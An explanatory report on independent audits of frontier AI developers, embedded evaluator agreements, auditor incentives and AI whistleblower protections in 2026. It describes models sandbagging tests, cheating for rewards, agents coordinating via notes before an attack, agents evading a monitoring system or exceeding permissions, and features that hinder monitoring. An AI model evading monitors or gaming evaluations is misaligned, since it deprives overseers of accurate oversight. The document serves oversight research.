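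A bad test result is usually still informative, though it too can be distorted if the model detects that it is being tested. A model may misbehave because it has detected that the situation is simulated. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case the low score understates what it can do.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access to deal with this, including to models' internal workings. This could help them see whether a model has recognised a test, but the earlier experiments with hidden behaviours suggest that tools for examining a model's internal workings still fail on the hardest cases. Studying what a model does in real use is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car on the road. For a model that has not been released, records of real use exist only inside the company, and only for the use that it monitors.

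## Outside auditors: access, publication and pay

An outside evaluator who wants to see how a model behaves inside a company needs the company's permission. They must also agree on what the evaluator may publish, and the company might not invite back an evaluator who causes trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms for such work in the autumn of 2026.

### What each level of access can reveal

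Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, in which an evaluator can only prompt the model. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, code and the results of internal tests. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with continuing access, may also be able to question staff.

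| Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the finished model | Dangerous abilities and bad behaviour that the right prompt brings out | Behaviour with a trigger that nobody thought to try |
| The model's weights and internal activity | Abilities hidden behind refusals, and signs that the model recognises a test | How the developer trained the model and what staff use it for |
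| Training records and logs of internal use | Suspicious training data, rewards for bad behaviour, and incidents before release | Anything the developer did not record or did not hand over |
| Staff and everyday work | Records the evaluator didn't know to ask for, and rules that people ignore in practice | Problems that staff haven't noticed or won't discuss |

A black-box evaluator who finds nothing wrong may have tried the wrong prompts. An evaluator with access to the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a harmful answer. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. Training records help the evaluator decide what to test. If a model earned rewards for cheating on coding exercises, for example, the evaluator should check whether it cheats elsewhere. The experiments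 with planted loyalties are another reason to give evaluators access to training data.

Developers worry that deeper access will lead to theft. Casper, Ezell and colleagues reply that evaluators can work on the company's premises, or run their analyses on its computers without taking a copy of the weights, and can sign binding confidentiality agreements. These measures protect the model fairly well but do less to protect ideas, because an evaluator who learns how a company trains its models will still know it after the audit ends.

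For several years evaluators mainly tested models before release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods. Anthropic then began showing evaluators its reasoning about risk as well. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and issued an updated review when it expected Anthropic to change the public text.

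An evaluator who reviews a company's report can find errors in the argument but starts from the questions the company chose. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review. It also wanted outsiders to carry out their own assessments.

### From the September pledges to the October dispute

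On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match this, and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for much more control than this, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another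 at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters's sources were anonymous, but it also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company can decide what counts as confidential, such a clause gives it much of the control that the pledges ruled out.

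The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two notable security incidents earlier in the year, in one of which attackers stole a key for using public models. A group with access to unreleased models would be a more tempting target. But the profession is small, and a rule limiting each evaluator to one company would leave even fewer evaluators available to each developer. It would also prevent any one evaluator from comparing how two developers handle the same danger.

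One of the people Reuters interviewed said the talks with Anthropic had softened by 8 October. On 14 October METR published its own proposal for what developers should allow, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and about limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds model design because the evaluators may also work for other companies,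 though Anthropic says it will try to share design details when they matter enough. METR does not share the embedded team's work with its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing what Anthropic's August risk report concludes about chemical and biological weapons.

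On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies how models behave) and Goodfire (which makes tools for examining models' internal workings). The table combines the terms reported by CNA, given in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). "Unclear" marks terms that these sources do not settle.

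| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access to staff and internal messages | Redaction and publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | In place by 15 October, with the end date unclear | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague. Access to messages is unclear | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can criticise them publicly | None |
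| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved. No access to Slack | Two reports. OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A second study, of monitoring, is agreed in principle | Unclear | Access to staff is unclear. No access to Slack | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | None, under METR's general policy |
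| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved. No access to Slack | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. No results on internal-only models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Unclear | Access to staff is unclear. No access to Slack | Goodfire will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear |

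METR's study is about reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many approaches and earns rewards for those that succeed. This is a sensible focus, because OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another during this kind of training, before the attack on Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI admitted, in a footnote to its announcement, that the study would be narrower than the one METR had proposed.

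### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Transluce says its access at OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. This is stronger evidence of limited access than the complaints of outside critics, because an evaluator that has agreed to the terms has no obvious reason to understate the access they give.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging system. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to drop it quietly.

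Messages matter because people often record doubts there that never reach a formal report. An evaluator able to search OpenAI's messages from May to July would have had a good chance of finding the early warnings of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator limited to approved interviews would have had to know whom to ask.

A further restriction is that Apollo can publish what staff tell it only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring tool was off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs. If it found nothing conclusive, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of a public report, but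 it also gives the company a say over the sort of evidence that embedding is supposed to provide. If employees who aren't on the approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could easily discourage a nervous employee.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses who is interviewed.

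OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Some of the terms do give such access. Transluce will be able to read models' raw reasoning, for example, and Apollo can query versions of a model saved partway through training.

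Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators, but should also say plainly that it falls short of what Altman promised. He suspects that OpenAI is quietly replacing that promise with the weaker one it made in the White House Accord. OpenAI cited the Accord in its announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI has not ruled out a stronger arrangement, and Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access, though it and OpenAI have yet to settle the details.

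Under its agreement, Transluce will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and can take complaints about access straight to that committee. This may be more useful than access to Slack, because the committee has had to rely on the company's staff for information. It will now have at least one source of evidence that management can't edit, even if the public never sees the parts about internal-only models.

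### What evaluators have found so far

The first published results show both the value of close access and the limits on what outsiders learn from it. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The researchers worked with internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and the computers they used stayed in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring or exceed their permissions.

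OpenAI says less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic is unmonitored, but that figure doesn't measure how easily an agent could hide from a monitor that is running. Two outsiders found ways to do so within three weeks. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. The public received only a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI, and the pilot's terms did not allow the researchers to disclose independently what OpenAI had redacted.

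On 5 November METR published a study estimating that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The central measurement came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

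Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models might be less tuned to standard tests than its rivals' are. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stressed that this was very uncertain.

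Access mattered most when METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. A doubling in the pace of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework, so a reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below a threshold it had nearly reached. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating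 AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR was free to publish that criticism, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluations promised in September. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence must either trust METR's estimate or disregard it. A second evaluator with the same unredacted data could check METR's work without revealing the details to rivals.

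### Who chooses and pays the auditor

METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. Its money comes from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce is also unpaid for its work at OpenAI.

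Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to AI companies. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, to test its models. Anthropic and Accenture have also each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to auditing.

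An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company. OpenAI chose all four of its evaluators, approves the individual Transluce staff who may enter and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. A group that exists to study frontier models would lose much of its purpose if the developers stopped inviting it. Nobody has shown that this dependence has softened a report about an AI company, and METR's criticism of Anthropic is evidence against it. But the effect would be hard to detect, since an evaluator might choose a milder word or postpone an awkward question.

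Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) measured what can happen when companies choose and pay their auditors, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. About half kept the usual system, and the rest, chosen at random, had a new one with four features:

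1. Each factory received a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing its own.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, without the auditors knowing in advance which ones.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, or fine dust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so auditors reported at most about one in eight of the factories that were breaking the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

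The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The better audits also led factories to pollute less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between factories, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

Factories in the new system got random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't cleanly separate their effects. AI audits also differ from those in Gujarat, where any trained person could repeat a measurement with the same instruments and check it against a numerical limit. An AI evaluator often has to judge an argument about a model that keeps changing. Random assignment would also have only a handful of qualified evaluators to draw from, and some would know far more than others about a given danger.

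Central payment would be easier to copy. Developers could pay into a fund controlled by a public body, which would appoint the evaluators and could send a second team to repeat a sample of the first team's work. Neither central payment nor repeat checks would help much if developers could refuse to admit evaluators, so a law would have to guarantee access.

### Private certifiers with a government licence

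One way to build such a system is for governments to license independent verification organisations. These private bodies would certify whether a developer meets a standard, and governments would supervise the certifiers instead of examining every model themselves.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out an early version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Developers must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better methods. The main attraction is expertise, since private bodies could pay more than a government agency and hire faster. They could also update tests as the technology changes, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

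Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes voluntary certification. A developer that earned a certificate would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. This protection gives developers a reason to join, but it also removes some of the pressure that lawsuits would otherwise put on them. The public therefore benefits only if the certificate requires more care than the threat of lawsuits would have produced.

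The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, objects that developers would pick their own certifiers. A strict certifier would lose customers to a lenient one, much as an honest auditor in Gujarat would have had trouble finding work. Supporters can answer that a lenient certifier would risk losing its licence, but only if officials noticed that its standards had slipped. Supporters favour private certifiers because they think officials lack the expertise to judge frontier AI, so officials might notice only after an accident. Assigning certifiers at random would meet the objection more directly. It would remove some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, though certifiers could still compete for a place on the list.

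California lawmakers considered a scheme of this kind in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. As first written, the bill would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage that other people caused with its models. Accounts conflict over whether the bill became law or failed in 2026, so it is safer to treat it as a possible design than as a working scheme.

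Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report misconduct by them. A register might help companies avoid dishonest auditors, but it would do little to stop a company from seeking out a lenient one.

### How much an audit should prove

The White House Accord and Illinois' law both call for outside audits, but companies could use the word "audit" for anything from two days of prompting to years of inspection. A reader who hears that a model has passed an audit therefore needs to know what the auditor could have discovered.

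AVERI, an organisation that develops standards for auditing AI companies, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in 2026, with each higher level justifying more confidence in an audit's result. They would run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI wants auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information and to examine the company's practices as well as its models. It considers even the best current assessments weaker than audits in more established industries.

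Apollo's access to OpenAI is limited to four months and Transluce's to six weeks, and OpenAI controls much of what they see. METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems closer to continuous oversight, but it still depends largely on Anthropic's honesty, since METR has no legal power to demand a missing record or question an unwilling employee. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examination but concedes that the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that Anthropic can ask METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

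Evaluation teams are also very small for the job. METR's study of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The evaluators who examined the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they reported that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the evaluators, said the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, according to Mother Jones.

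Donations have paid for much of this work so far, and they keep evaluators independent of the companies they study. But donations don't automatically grow with the number of developers, models and training runs that need checking. A levy on large developers could, though someone other than the developers would have to decide how to spend it. New York already plans to fund its new AI office this way.

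## Employees as a source of warning

Outside evaluators are few and stay for weeks or months, but a frontier developer's own staff are there every day. They know which tests the company skipped and who argued against a launch, and none of this has to appear in a filing or a system card. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October 2026 that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, the executives answered that testing needed to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers took this account from The New York Times. If that account is right, people inside OpenAI had identified a serious weakness long before any outsider could.

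Those two employees went to their bosses. The law might not have protected them if they had gone to the government instead. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Private-sector workers usually have protection only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states other than New York protect only reports of broken laws. Poorly monitored testing of a dangerous model may not break any law. Federal employees, by contrast, have protection when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if nobody has done anything illegal.

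### The 2024 dispute at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counts him among eight people known for their safety concerns who left at about that time. OpenAI wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, but he refused, risking the loss of nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the terms, though no law had forced it to.

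In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could protect their trade secrets.

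Even without such an agreement, an employee who speaks up may have trouble proving why the company later dismissed them. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the allegation was a pretext and that he was dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders could not tell who was right in either case.

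### What the law protects now

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, includes the state's first protections written for AI workers. The table compares them with those in the European Union and those in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Current and former employees, and contractors |
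| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers | Breaches of the Act | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers to the public or national security |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited circumstances | The government, or people inside the company |
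| What happens if the company retaliates | A court can order it to stop and make it pay the employee's legal costs | The company must prove that it had other, justified reasons | The employee has six years to bring a claim |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection since August 2026 | Pending |

SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors and most of a developer's other staff. A data centre engineer who sees that agents have escaped their sandbox would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal acts. Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53's high bar for reporting a danger, which must meet the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. But a covered employee can also report a breach of the company's published safety framework, because SB 53 makes such breaches illegal. A breach could be easier to show than the risk of a future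 catastrophe. In both cases the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

The law's rule on proof addresses the problem of pretexts. The employee must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the company's response, and share the reports with the board every quarter. This gives directors who distrust the chief executive's account another source of information. From 2027 the attorney general will publish yearly summaries of the reports the state receives, which should show whether anyone is using this route.

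The EU's AI Office opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. Protection for people who report comes from a general whistleblower directive that each member country has written into its own law, so it may be of little use to someone employed in San Francisco. The protection also applies only to reports of breaches of the AI Act, so it may not cover warnings about internal research.

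Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Legal 500 also reports that the bill covers contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added them. The bill would stop companies from forcing disputes with whistleblowers into private arbitration, so a court could examine the evidence in public.

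### The dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. One of their concerns was whether people could still follow how its models think. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, and monitors can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The three had warned internally that new model designs could make this monitoring harder.

In September 2026 OpenAI was investigating a leak about opaque recurrence, a feature of GPT-6 Astra that could make the model harder to monitor, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security team suspected three of the company's safety researchers of giving secret model designs to an outside safety researcher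 and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their messages to disappear in Signal chats with the outside researcher. A week later OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Constantin identifies the outside researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) dates the dismissals to 1 October. Two days earlier, OpenAI's president had signed the White House Accord, which commits the company to outside audits.

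The table gives the researchers' own accounts, as reported in three articles. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) is an NPR report published by KJZZ, and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) is an Associated Press report published by ABC News. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) is an opinion article by Koch and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers.

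| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Worked on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and never leaked intellectual property |
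| Wang | Coined the term "pacing" for slowing development so that safety can catch up | She opened an executive's email | She still had access from earlier work, opened it by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on 9 October, in a statement reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). The company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

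Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of information. The account of the phone inspection comes from the Journal's reporting, though Korbak later joked that "disappearing messages were too much security". OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three allegedly mishandled or released any evidence. The researchers deny leaking anything and say they never received a written explanation. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. The disappearing messages don't settle the dispute, because they are a sensible precaution for people who discuss security but also erase the record of what someone sent.

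On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz collects posts that the three researchers wrote while they worked at OpenAI. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill all humans at more than 10%. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and was glad to be allowed to say so. OpenAI had evidently tolerated harsh public criticism, which makes it less likely that they lost their jobs for criticism alone. It could still have objected to their contact with outsiders. Balesni has raised a less sinister possibility, that people at the company ran a bad investigation because they were short of sleep after a difficult summer. Mowshowitz thinks most outsiders believe the researchers because of OpenAI's record, but he accepts that the company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself.

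On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models, and let its safety staff talk openly with outside researchers. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed. On 29 October the House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They set a deadline of 13 November.

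Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. That did not happen, and METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced on 16 November. The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. The agreement with Apollo sets one such rule, which requires Apollo to tell OpenAI when unapproved staff contact it. This does not ease Wang's fear that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

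### Whether SB 53 protects talking to evaluators

SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who gave METR or Redwood confidential information. Korbak and Balesni could argue that they were covered employees, since both had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They might also persuade a court that a model nobody can monitor poses a catastrophic risk. But METR and Redwood are private organisations, and the law protects reports only to government authorities and certain people inside the company. An employee whose job includes talking to evaluators has the company's permission to do so, but the company sets the limits of that permission.

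Korbak says he raised concerns about monitoring inside OpenAI for months, and he believes they were the real reason for his dismissal. SB 53 might protect him for these internal warnings if he raised them with a manager and had reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic. He would have to show that the warnings had probably contributed to OpenAI's decision. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information. A judge could examine the evidence that the public hasn't seen.

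The federal bill would lower the threshold for how serious a danger must be, but it too is designed for reports to the government and within the company. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the people employees may tell. They would then have to decide which evaluators can be trusted with confidential information, and a licensing scheme for auditors could help.

### Limits on what employees can reveal

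AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A leaked model design could help a careless rival catch up, and Anthropic withholds its designs even from METR's embedded team. Spying is also a concern for OpenAI. Free Press Journal reports that before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even a critic. Protecting reports to a government office that can keep them confidential is therefore easier to justify than protecting every disclosure to the press.

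Speaking out can still harm an employee's finances and career, even with legal protection. An employee may have most of their wealth in the company's shares and only a handful of other frontier developers to work for. The federal bill offers no reward, unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for people who report securities fraud. Speaking as a group is safer. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. Wang guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. The California Attorney General has since quoted a warning from current and former OpenAI employees in the lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Employees who sign a public letter can show that many insiders are worried, but they can't include the confidential evidence that worries them.

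A single employee also sees only part of the company and may misjudge what they see. Before the Hugging Face attack, no one at OpenAI had all the evidence. Splitting work between teams makes a secret loyalty harder to plant, but it also leaves each person with less to report. Whoever receives a warning needs the authority to ask other teams for the rest of the evidence.

The number of people who could give a warning may also shrink. Suppose that 50 employees can see a problem and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

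1 − 0.95⁵⁰

or about 92%. If colleagues' dismissals frighten the staff and cut each person's chance to 2%, the total falls to 64%. If AI then takes over most of the research and only five people can see the problem, it falls to 10%. Even if those five were as willing to speak as before, it would be only 23%. Forethought's concern that AI could replace the people whose refusal might stop a coup applies here too, since an AI agent that takes over a researcher's work will report a danger only if someone has designed it to.

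## Investigations and lawsuits

An employee's warning usually covers only part of what happened, but an attorney general who receives one can demand the rest with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or answer questions. A judge can punish a company that disobeys it. Once a lawsuit begins, each side can also obtain the other's records and question its people under oath before trial, in a stage called discovery. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution for perjury. If the state wins, the court can order the company to change how it works.

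An outside auditor has none of these powers, but it can start work within days, while a lawsuit may take years. A company may also show a friendly reviewer information that it would resist giving to a prosecutor.

### What METR and Redwood could learn in six days

Wijk and colleagues originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July 2026. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, or records of what an agent did and thought, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. The researchers told OpenAI that this set was incomplete. In mid-August, OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, including some transcripts they already had. To check what was still missing, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that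 they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the research prototype behind most of the attack because OpenAI had locked it away.

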